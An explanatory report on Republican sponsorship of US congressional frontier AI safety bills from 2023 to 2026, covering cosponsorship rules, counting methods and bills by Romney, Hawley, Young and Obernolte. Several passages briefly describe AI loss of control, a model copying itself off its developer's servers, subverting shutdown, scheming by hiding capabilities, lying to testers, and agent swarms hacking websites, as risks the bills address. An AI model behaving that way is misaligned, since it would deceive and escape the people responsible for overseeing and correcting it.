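# Republican sponsorship of federal frontier AI safety bills, 2023–2026

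## How sponsorship works and which bills are counted

Frontier AI safety bills are proposals in the United States Congress to test, monitor or restrain the most capable artificial intelligence models. Members of both parties introduced such bills between January 2023 and December 2026. Some Republicans sponsored these bills by introducing them, or cosponsored them by adding their names as supporters. Republican sponsorship matters because the party began both Congresses of the period with a House majority, and few laws pass with votes from only one party.

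A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually set the threshold by the computing power used in training, or by the developer's spending or revenue. California's 2025 frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass death or very large damage from a model. Each bill sets its own threshold; California's is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot readily stop it. A terrorist who uses a model to help develop a pathogen poses a catastrophic risk without any loss of control, while a model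 that copied itself off its developer's servers would be out of control even if nobody was harmed.

### From introduction to expiry

Each bill has one sponsor, the member who introduces it in their own chamber, either the House of Representatives (435 members) or the Senate (100). House sponsors place the text in the "hopper", a wooden box on the chamber floor, or email it to the Clerk. The bill then gets a number, with the prefix H.R. in the House and S. in the Senate, and goes to one or more committees, normally on the same day in the House. After that, the sponsor cannot change the text, and even a cosmetic correction requires an amendment or a new bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of House Bills* (2025).

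The choice of committee can decide whether a bill advances. One committee may be friendlier to it than another, and senators often want their bills sent to a committee they sit on, according to the Congressional Research Service's (2015) advice on introducing Senate bills. The committee may hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to report it (send it back to the full chamber). The next step is a floor vote. The House has a faster procedure that limits debate and amendment but requires a two-thirds majority, which in practice means votes from both parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to introducing House bills. A bill that passes goes through committee and a floor vote in the other chamber, and then to the president to sign or veto.

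Few bills become law. *A Network-Based Measure of Cosponsorship Influence on Bill Passage* (Sotoudeh, Porter and Krishnagopal, 2024) reports that, from 2009 to 2019, 7 to 13 percent of House bills in each two-year Congress passed the House and 3 to 4 percent became law. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so a member who wants to try again must reintroduce the text with a new number and an empty list of cosponsors. Some proposals become law as part of a larger measure, such as the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, but the larger measure does not carry over the names of the original bill's sponsor and cosponsors.

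The years 2023–2026 cover two Congresses. The 118th ran from January 3, 2023 to January 3, 2025. The 119th began that day, shortly before the change of administration, and ends on January 3, 2027, so in early December 2026 its bills still had about a month to gain or lose cosponsors. The 117th Congress, which ended on January 3, 2023, serves only as a baseline, and its bills are not in the totals.

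### Sponsors, cosponsors and companions

Several members may submit a bill together, but the rules of both chambers recognize only the first one named as the sponsor. The others are cosponsors, and those who sign on the day of introduction are called original cosponsors. In the House, members can join until the last committee handling the bill has reported it or been discharged from considering it. In the Senate, joining after introduction requires unanimous consent, meaning that no senator objects. A representative can withdraw as a cosponsor by announcing it on the House floor, while a senator needs unanimous consent. Because cosponsors can join and leave, any count of them needs a date.

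Congress.gov labels original cosponsors, but the label is sometimes wrong. Dobson and Lollis (2026), in *Congressional Bipartisanship Scores by Member and Issue Area, 1983–2024*, checked it against the dates for almost 2.5 million cosponsorships and found 28,760 labeled original although the member had signed after the bill's introduction. These errors make up 1.16 percent of all cosponsorships and about 3 percent of those with the label. One such error would matter on a bill with two Republican names, so it is safer to compare the dates.

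The one-sponsor rule also obscures partnerships, because when a Democrat and a Republican write a bill together, one of them has to be listed as a cosponsor. Some House members want to change this. *Carey Cosponsors Resolution to Improve Bipartisan Cooperation in Congress*, from Rep. Mike Carey's office, describes a resolution to allow "Dual Sponsors", one Democrat and one Republican. Under the current rule, a tally of Republican sponsors alone would miss every joint bill with a Democrat as sponsor. This report therefore counts sponsors and cosponsors alike, and uses "signature" to mean one member's name on one bill in either role.

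Members can cosponsor bills only in their own chamber. Supporters in the other chamber can introduce a companion bill, which has the same or nearly the same text but its own number, sponsor and cosponsor list. This report counts a companion pair as two bills. A discussion draft is text that a member or committee releases for comment without introducing it. It has no bill number or formal sponsor, so this report does not count it.

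### What a signature shows

Cosponsoring a bill is a limited public endorsement of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of Senate Bills* (2023) warns against equating cosponsorship with a vote for final passage. A committee may amend the text into something the cosponsor no longer wants, and some senators sign as a courtesy. Everett Dirksen, the Senate Republican leader of the 1960s, admitted in a 1967 debate that he had signed long bills without reading them because of a good "sales talk". He added that removing his name afterward would affront a colleague.

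Signing a bill also carries little political risk. Sotoudeh and colleagues report a common argument among researchers that a member can claim credit with voters if the bill passes and suffers no real consequence if it fails, as most bills do. There is still evidence that members mean to support the bills they sign. Bernhard and Sulkin (2013), in *Commitment and Consequences*, argue that cosponsorship makes a promise of support credible, and Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2021), in *Are Bipartisan Lawmakers More Effective?*, cite their work for the finding that members rarely vote against a bill they have signed. Signing can be both sincere and low-risk because so few bills reach a vote that members rarely have to act on their promise.

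In *Representation, Competing Principals, and Waffling on Bills in US Legislatures*, Harden used records from the US House and 46 state lower chambers to study members whose voters and party leaders want different things. These members were more likely to support a bill at first and then change their minds. A House Republican whose constituents fear AI and whose leaders oppose new rules would be in that position.

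Researchers disagree about what it shows when a cosponsor joins a bill at introduction rather than later. Dobson and Lollis treat an original cosponsor from the other party as the clearest signal of bipartisan support. In *Disentangling Active and Passive Cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress*, Russo, Gote and colleagues (2022) trained a model on more than 50,000 bills and 120,000 speeches to predict whether a cosponsor had joined at introduction or later. They concluded that original cosponsors mainly back the sponsor, while later ones mainly back the content. If so, a Republican who joins a Democrat's AI bill on the first day may be showing trust in a colleague more than a view about AI. But they inferred these motives from what predicts the timing, and later signers have social reasons too. In *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress*, Pereira, Preti and colleagues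 (2026) compared the members behind about 1.46 million later House signatures with random members who had not joined the same bill. Past collaboration with the members already on a bill predicted who would join next better than past collaboration with its sponsor did, though shared committees could explain part of that.

The same study compared the party mix of sponsor lists on House and Senate measures from 1973 to 2025 with a random draw from the chamber. Its score runs from −1 (far fewer Democrats than chance would give) to +1 (far more). House measures with two to four names, including the sponsor, averaged +0.13 under Democratic sponsors and −0.17 under Republican ones, both fairly close to random mixing. Democratic-sponsored measures with 41 to 72 names averaged +0.84. Republican-sponsored measures were most partisan at 13 to 40 names, averaging about −0.50, and the very largest lists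 of both parties were more mixed again. Short lists score closer to zero partly because a bill with one cosponsor cannot score near either extreme. But Democratic-sponsored lists of two to four names could have averaged as high as +0.58, so +0.13 is still low.

Short lists are also common. By the study's counts, about a third of House measures with any cosponsor, and more than half of those in the Senate, had four names or fewer. The average House bill from 2009 to 2019 had around 20 cosponsors, but a few lists of several hundred pull that average up. A frontier AI bill with one Republican and one Democrat is therefore ordinary. Cross-party cooperation has survived polarization best in this form, and such a bill is weak evidence of where either party stands.

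A short list of cosponsors doesn't prove that the sponsor sought more and failed to get them. In the House, the sponsor signs the form that adds cosponsors and decides when to submit it. Some sponsors keep the list small, or add members in pairs, one from each party, so that the bill doesn't look partisan. They have some reason to do this. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues found that between 1973 and 2016, members whose cosponsors were more evenly split by party got more of their bills through committee and into law, though the researchers don't claim that the balance was the cause.

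Having many cosponsors helps a bill less than one might expect. Pereira and colleagues found that bills with more cosponsors pass their chamber more often, but again did not show cause. Older research quoted by the Congressional Research Service concluded that cosponsorship matters for success "but only barely". The only formal reward in the House is for bills that keep 290 cosponsors for 25 legislative days. These can go on a special calendar, from which the Speaker must schedule at least one bill in most weeks the House meets. That duty stops after September 30 of an even-numbered year, so it has already ended for the 119th Congress.

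Introduction dates also distort comparisons of cosponsor counts. Bills introduced late in a Congress gain cosponsors faster than early ones but finish with fewer, because they have less time to collect them. A bill introduced in autumn 2026 with three cosponsors was not necessarily less well received than one introduced in early 2025 with ten.

### Which bills count

This report counts a bill if it has a number in the 118th or 119th Congress and addresses advanced AI models through at least one of four means: evaluation of the models, reporting about them, an oversight body, or measures against catastrophic risk. A bill that meets these criteria counts whether or not its backers argued for it on national security grounds.

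The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act clearly meets the criteria for inclusion. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced it in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. It would require developers of advanced models to take part in a new testing program at the Department of Energy.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, another Hawley bill, is not counted, even though it contains a reporting duty. According to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, it would require large employers and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter on layoffs, hiring and retraining connected with AI. Those reports would not show what a model can do or whether it is safe.

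The American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), sponsored by California Democrat Ted Lieu, is a borderline case. It would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, into law and give it $10 million for fiscal year 2027. The center would define technical measures of AI safety and standardize red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Those provisions would qualify on their own, so this report counts the bill, even though it also covers research computing, school programs, tax credits for employee training and penalties for deepfakes, and was referred to seven House committees. Republican cosponsorship is weak evidence of interest in frontier safety, however, because a member may have signed on for any of the other provisions.

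### Three ways to count Republicans

Suppose four bills pass the test, and four invented Republicans, P, Q, R and S, sign them as follows.

| Bill | Republicans who signed |
|---|---|
| Bill A, 118th Congress | P |
| Bill A again, reintroduced in the 119th | P |
| Bill B, 119th Congress | P, Q, R, S |
| Bill C, 119th Congress | none |

Three of the four bills have at least one Republican signature, for a total of six signatures from four distinct Republicans. If P had not been in Congress, the number of bills with a Republican signature would fall from three to one and the number of signatures from six to three, but the number of distinct Republicans would fall only from four to three.

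A single busy member can inflate the count of bills more easily than the count of signatures or of distinct Republicans. The count of signatures gives weight to repeated support, but one popular bill with many cosponsors can dominate it. The count of distinct Republicans best shows how far interest has spread through the party, though it treats someone who signed one bill as a favor the same as someone who introduced five. This report needs all three counts, with separate totals for the House and Senate because the House has many more possible signers.

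Percentages for individual members are best avoided because few members have many more than two frontier AI bills. When Dobson and Lollis score a member's bipartisanship within one policy area, they adjust the score toward the average for that chamber and Congress. For a member with only two bills in the area, that average makes up half the score.

Like Dobson and Lollis, this count assigns independents to the party they caucus with and counts members who switch parties under the party they belonged to when they signed each bill. Dobson and Lollis exclude bills without cosponsors because such bills provide no evidence about cooperation between parties. This count includes those bills, so a Republican who is the only sponsor of a frontier AI bill counts once.

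## Bills requiring federal review before a model is released

Two of the bills in this count would require federal review before a developer could release a model. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator from Utah, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S.5616) on December 19, 2024. Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938) on September 29, 2025. Both bills use the same computing threshold and include fines in the millions of dollars. Romney's bill would let a federal agency block a model because of its test results, while Hawley's would allow this only if the developer had failed to cooperate.

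### The Romney framework of April 2024

S.5616 began as a letter that Romney sent in April 2024 to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group with Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican; Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat; and Angus King, a Maine independent who caucuses with the Democrats. Reed's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described the proposal as the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks from advanced AI. The senators wanted federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. They left open whether an agency or a coordinating body should do this, and asked for public comments by May 17.

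The bill settled on the Commerce Department, added radiological threats to the list, and gained a fifth senator, Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. Romney's stated reasons became narrower. In April he spoke of risks to national security "and our humanity at large". The nearly identical sentence in the December announcement from Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, mentions only national security.

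Only 15 days of the 118th Congress remained, and Romney, who had not sought reelection, was leaving when it ended. He offered the bill as a starting point for Congress and the incoming administration, and so late in the session it could be little more. Moran's signature is more significant than the late date suggests, because he had backed the framework eight months earlier and said that he and his colleagues wrote the bill after hearing from the technology industry.

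### Review by the Commerce Department

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) covers models that were trained using more than 10^26 operations, are available to people in the United States, and are either general-purpose or designed for work on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. A Chinese laboratory that offered such a model to Americans would therefore fall under the same rules as an American one.

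A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office would run the system. The president would appoint its head, an under secretary of commerce with national security experience, subject to Senate confirmation. Eight other federal bodies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, would each lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements, could give technical help to the office and to developers.

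The office would have a year to design an evaluation, which Hassan's office called a "take-home test" because developers would run it on their own models. The test would compare a model with a baseline of how well a person could create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without any covered frontier model. For example, if someone with textbooks, a search engine and a small AI model could get halfway to making a toxin, the test would measure how much further the new model could take that person. Because the baseline excludes every covered model, a developer could not defend a dangerous model by saying a rival's was just as dangerous.

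The developer would then send the office its results and a written notice that it wanted to deploy the model. "Deploy" includes selling access and releasing the model openly. The under secretary could then begin a review, but would not have to. Reviewers would have 90 days from accepting the notice to grade the results against a standard rubric and decide whether the safeguards were good enough. They could demand more materials from the developer, but the bill does not direct them to repeat the test, so the quality of a review could depend on the quality of the developer's own testing.

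If the review found insufficiently mitigated risks to national security, the under secretary could prohibit deployment. The office would have to notify the developer within five days of finishing the review, and explain its decision. The developer could then submit new material for a second review, or appeal to the secretary of commerce, with 90 days allowed for each. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. Other violations of the act would bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

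Hassan's office said that the bill would "ensure a presumption of approval". The text has no such clause, although some provisions favor approval. Reviews are optional, and the ban on deployment applies only to models that the under secretary has prohibited. The bill does not expressly require developers to wait out the 90 days after giving notice, but the secretary could add a waiting period through rules on timing. Without such rules, it is unclear whether a developer could deploy a model if the office did not respond.

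S.5616 would also impose duties that begin before release. Developers would have to follow federal standards for red-teaming during training and for protecting model weights (the numerical values that a model learns) from theft. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have to check the identity of foreign customers and report suspicious ones. Owners of the largest data centers would have to report their locations. The reporting threshold is 10^20 operations per second, so a center at that threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would reach the bill's training threshold in less than 12 days.

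### Testing by the Energy Department

Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* appeared as President Trump was moving away from his predecessor's safety-centered approach to AI, as FedScoop noted in *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. The Senate bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution of Congress approving it became law.

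The bill requires everyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use to take part in a new Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program at the Energy Department. They must also provide whatever the secretary requests for the program, which may include the system's code, training data and weights. Both requirements apply even to developers who have only taken steps to begin a training run, so the department could request materials long before a model was ready for release.

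The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program. Its staff would run standardized and classified tests. In some, testers as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies would try to get past a model's safeguards. Outside assessors would take part where feasible. The developer would then receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures the testers identified.

The bill prohibits deployment by anyone who has not met the two duties, but it sets no passing grade for the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that performed very poorly. The bill also doesn't define "participate" or set a deadline for the tests. The department might allow a model to be released while testing continued, or it might decide that participation meant waiting for the report.

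Hawley's bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, for breaking either duty or for deploying a model without meeting them. Romney's bill caps the fine at $1 million a day. Over a year, Hawley's minimum comes to $365 million, nearly three-quarters of the revenue of a company at California's $500 million threshold, but a much larger company might be able to pay it and carry on. Hawley's bill has no prison term.

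### Loss of control and superintelligence

Hawley's program would cover a much wider range of dangers than Romney's office. Its testers would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers weaponization by foreign adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure, but also loss of control, "scheming behavior" and significant damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets. A system schemes when it deceives the people who design or operate it, for example by hiding what it can do.

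The bill defines loss of control very broadly. The definition includes a system that subverts its own shutdown, a case that worries safety researchers. But it also includes one that behaves contrary to its programming or operates beyond its intended scope, even if its operators could switch it off at once. Taken literally, the definition would cover ordinary software bugs, so almost every model would have a high chance of an "incident", and the department would have to decide for itself which incidents were serious.

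The bill defines artificial superintelligence more strictly, as a system that has three characteristics or could easily be modified to have them: it can work autonomously for long periods toward broad goals, it can match or exceed people at most tasks, and it could potentially change itself in ways that might escape human control. The program would help Congress judge whether existing systems could reach that point. It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization," an unusual phrase in a Republican's bill. The department could propose a takeover, but the bill would not give it the power to carry one out.

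Hawley's bill would require the energy secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, and then update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, and propose automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In effect, the bill would postpone deciding what to prohibit until the government had gathered its own evidence.

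Romney's bill would let the Commerce Department block the release of a model that exceeded the computing threshold and gave a novice real help in making a nerve agent. Under Hawley's bill, the Energy Department would document the danger, but a developer that cooperated could still release the model.

Neither bill would let the government block a model's release simply because the model resisted human control, for example by lying to its testers or trying to disable its off switch. The review office in Romney's bill could not require a test for that behavior, because the bill limits the evaluation to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The office could act only if the behavior also posed one of those risks, as it might if the model could hack its way out of the developer's servers. Testers under Hawley's bill would look for this behavior, but they could not block the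 release.

### The sponsors' reasons

Romney and Moran argued for review by citing the danger that enemies would misuse AI. Romney wanted to keep advanced AI from "terrorists and adversaries", and Moran spoke of extreme risks to national security. Both said in the same statements that the United States should keep its competitive edge. Hassan's office compared the proposed review to that of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. The comparison made a new power over private companies look familiar to Republicans who already accepted that kind of screening.

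In his office's launch statement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley said that Big Tech's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported". He listed national security, civil liberties and labor protections among his concerns. His Democratic partner, Richard Blumenthal, made a similar case in remarks that the business news site PYMNTS quoted, saying that a federal body should examine models for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties.

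This report calls a bill "security-framed" if its title, purpose clause or launch statement gives national security as the main reason for the bill. Romney's bill clearly fits, but Hawley's does not, because its launch statement lists security as only one of several reasons and its purpose clause is mainly about giving Congress evidence for future regulation. Hawley was much harsher about the companies than Romney, yet oddly his bill would give the government less power to stop them.

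### Delay, cost and competition with China

Under Romney's bill, developers would know how long a delay could last. If the office blocked a model after 90 days, a second review could take another 90 and an appeal 90 more, about nine months in all. The sponsors' answer to this concern was a presumption of approval, but it is less convincing because they did not write it into the bill. Hawley's bill sets no schedule, so a company might face no delay, or an open-ended one if the department insisted on finishing its tests before release. That uncertainty could be harder to plan around than a fixed wait.

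In *Review* (2025), the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News conceded that Hawley's bill gives the Energy Department no formal regulatory authority, but argued that compulsory disclosure backed by penalties makes it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. The blog is right that the bill regulates in practice, since a company must surrender its code and weights before it can sell its product. The claim that regulation will grow is a forecast, though the bill gives grounds for it by ordering the department to recommend licensing requirements. Hawley described the measure more modestly, as "common-sense testing" that would leave Congress and the public better informed.

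The bills also differ in funding. Romney's bill authorizes $50 million for the new office, although a separate spending law would have to provide the money. Hawley's bill provides no new funding, according to the blog, yet it calls for expert attackers, classified facilities and a working program within three months. Without extra money or staff, the department would probably test slowly and delay releases.

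The sponsors' main answer to concerns about companies' costs was that the bills would affect only the most advanced models. Romney's bill also states that new rules should not keep out new entrants. But it counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model (adjusts it with further training) as a developer, so a small firm that adapted a very large open model could become subject to federal security and reporting standards. Hawley's bill has a milder version of this problem because it applies to those who modify a system only if they do so "substantially."

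In 2026, the objection Republican leaders pressed hardest was competition with China, which they raised against AI regulation in general rather than these two bills. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The next day, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that China's president had promised to do nothing to stand in AI's way.

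Romney had tried to meet this objection in advance, starting with his bill's title. His best answer is that the bill's definitions would subject any foreign developer that wanted American users to the same review. American companies would still bear a burden that Chinese ones could avoid by selling elsewhere. The bill's security standards partly offset this, since a stolen model would help China more than a delayed one. Hawley's bill is weaker on security. It would let a government department collect the code and weights of every leading American model, but it has no clause on protecting them from theft, whereas Romney's at least requires procedures to safeguard sensitive information.

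### Hawley's campaign for a vote

S.2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, where neither Hawley nor Blumenthal had a seat. Its prospects improved slightly when Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor on March 19, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). At Hawley's request, she also joined two of his other AI bills that day, one on legal standards for AI products and the other on job losses. Signing all three at once is stronger evidence of support for Hawley's AI agenda as a whole than of a particular interest in testing frontier models.

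*New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) suggested that Blackburn, as a subcommittee chair, might now have enough influence to get the bill considered, though industry opposition could still stop it. Three months later, the bill had not advanced. A June 2026 copy of the *S. 2938* page on Legisletter, a bill tracker, lists Blumenthal and Blackburn as the only cosponsors, so none of the committee's other 14 Republicans had joined. The bill had two Republican sponsors, Hawley and Blackburn, the same number as Romney's bill had at introduction.

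In September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal then wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S.2938. In the letter, which Solender reported on September 15, they cited recent incidents in which swarms of AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems. They wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Labor markets and civil liberties had been prominent at the bill's launch a year earlier, but the senators now put cyberattacks and loss of control first.

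There were few ways to get a vote. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Johnson had signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted a Hawley safety bill among three Senate proposals with no timetable for a vote. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the election as "essentially shut" by September 16. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus in Congress while Trump remained opposed to regulation.

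Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, was negotiating a different bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In late September he told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that they had no agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Senate negotiators had meanwhile drafted a measure that would let the government block unsafe models, a power much like the one in Romney's bill, and would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

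Passing Hawley's bill by unanimous consent looked no more promising, since any senator could block it. A Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Hawley's views on AI regulation also put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

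By October 1, Hawley had already introduced another AI bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). After heavy Republican losses in the midterms, he urged his Senate colleagues to legislate before they lost their majority. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) focused on a proposed pause on data centers. Hawley and Blumenthal's letter had led to no reported vote on S.2938 by early December 2026.

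## Bills creating voluntary testing programs and standards bodies

Romney's bill lapsed with the 118th Congress, and Hawley's had not advanced by June 2026. Between July 2024 and June 2026, committees in both chambers approved bills that would have the government test advanced models but give it no power to stop a release. The main ones would write CAISI, which began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, into law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Because no statute establishes the center, a later secretary could rename it again or close it.

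### How voluntary testing works

The House's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) describes the process in the most detail. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which replaced the bill's original text, would place the center in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The director would sign a voluntary agreement with a developer to get access to its model. Staff would then run classified or unclassified tests for risks to national or economic security, including whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers have some reason to agree, since few private companies employ people with the clearances to judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct.

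Companies in a foreign adversary could not sign an agreement, but the director would still have to evaluate their models. Staff would probably test whatever those companies had made public, such as model weights a Chinese laboratory had posted for download.

The center would have 180 days after enactment to publish a definition of the covered systems, based on capabilities that matter for national or economic security. The bill itself sets no computing threshold. The center would also research ways to measure what AI systems can and cannot do. NIST would use this work in voluntary standards for testing and securing models. The director would check whether companies adopted the standards and what stopped those that did not.

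If the tests showed that a new model gave a novice real help in making a nerve agent, the director could warn the developer, report directly to the National Security Council and publish the evaluation. The bill grants no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority, so the director could not delay the model's release. The director also could not publish information supplied by the developer without the developer's consent.

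The bill would also bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using that information to regulate the developer's related activities. The clause probably makes the tests more informative, because companies would share less if their disclosures could be used against them. But a regulator who wanted to act on the nerve-agent problem might have to discover it independently.

The Senate's main bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), relies even more on voluntary cooperation. The center would assess AI systems using only public or volunteered information. NIST and the Energy Department would also run a seven-year testing program that gives priority to security weaknesses, including a system's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own. Vendors of large general-purpose models could submit them for testing, but the program could not require anyone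 to disclose anything.

In *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?*, Tsalidis and Klein (2024) reviewed the earlier House and Senate versions for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. They argued that relying on voluntary cooperation would probably limit what either body could achieve. They also wanted the government to do its own red-teaming, and criticized the Senate text for mentioning only "supporting" it. The 2026 Senate bill keeps that wording.

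### The Future of AI Innovation Acts

Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the first Future of AI Innovation Act (S.4178) on April 18, 2024. Two Republicans, Todd Young of Indiana and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, cosponsored it that day. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) also lists Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who joined later. The final list of nine senators had four Republicans, four Democrats and Kyrsten Sinema, an Arizona independent.

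The committee approved the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024 by voice vote on July 31, 2024, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. The Lobby's bill-tracking page shows that the bill reached the Senate's calendar but got no floor vote.

Young introduced the new version (S.3952) on February 26, 2026, with Cantwell, Blackburn and Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper. The same four senators had backed the 2024 bill when it was introduced, with Cantwell as sponsor and Young as a cosponsor. Counting only sponsors would therefore show a Republican gain, even though the same two Republicans backed both bills. The new version had no other cosponsors as of September 3, 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk (2026).

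The center has nearly the same mission in both versions, which is to help companies and federal agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The 2026 version gives it more functions. The center would examine safeguards against using AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and help agencies run their own evaluations, a kind of support that Tsalidis and Klein had found missing in 2024. It would also list occupations that need AI training and study how the government could use AI to combat fraud, tasks that have little to do with the safety of frontier models.

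Both versions also have provisions aimed at China. In 2024 the committee adopted an amendment from Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, to keep China out of international AI coalitions until it met its World Trade Organization commitments. The 2026 bill would deny the center's resources to any entity under the control or influence of certain foreign governments, including China's.

*Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, presented the bill as a way to keep the United States ahead in a global race, with benefits for economic growth and national security. The office also collected industry endorsements in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), including one from the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, which praised NIST's ability to assess national security risks and said the agency lacked resources.

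### The House bills

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force, led the effort in that chamber and introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) on September 9, 2024. The U.S. House's *H.R. 9497* (2024) lists three original cosponsors: Republican Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, who chaired the House Science Committee, and California Democrats Ted Lieu and Zoe Lofgren. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) says the bill would have created a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" and authorized $10 million for it.

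OpenAI, Anthropic and Google endorsed the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). The Center for AI Policy, a safety advocacy group, also endorsed it. Companies had little to fear because they could decline the tests, and advocates could hope that the bill's proposed center would later gain stronger powers. The committee approved the bill by voice vote two days after its introduction, but the full House did not take it up.

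Obernolte tried again twice in 2026. In April he joined Lieu in introducing the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), which combines over 20 earlier proposals and recommendations, according to Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* (2026). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the package but said mandatory testing should come next.

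On June 18, 2026, Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act*, with three Republican original cosponsors: Brian Babin of Texas, Tracey Mann of Kansas and Scott Franklin of Florida. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina was the only Democrat to cosponsor it that day.

The number of Republicans on the bills at introduction therefore rose from two in 2024 to four in 2026. Later tallies by AIP, a physics organization that tracks science legislation, show a larger change among Democrats. AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* lists three Republicans and eight Democrats, while AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republicans and two Democrats. Both tallies appear to include the sponsor. One Republican on each bill was the committee's chairman, Lucas in 2024 and Babin in 2026, so part of the Republican support may have been due to that position.

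### The TEST AI and VET AI Acts

Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the TEST AI Act in 2023 and again as S.1633 in May 2025. The bill would have NIST and the Energy Department run a pilot program to develop ways of measuring AI systems. Senator Jim Risch's office (2025) said the results would help make the systems used by federal agencies trustworthy and secure.

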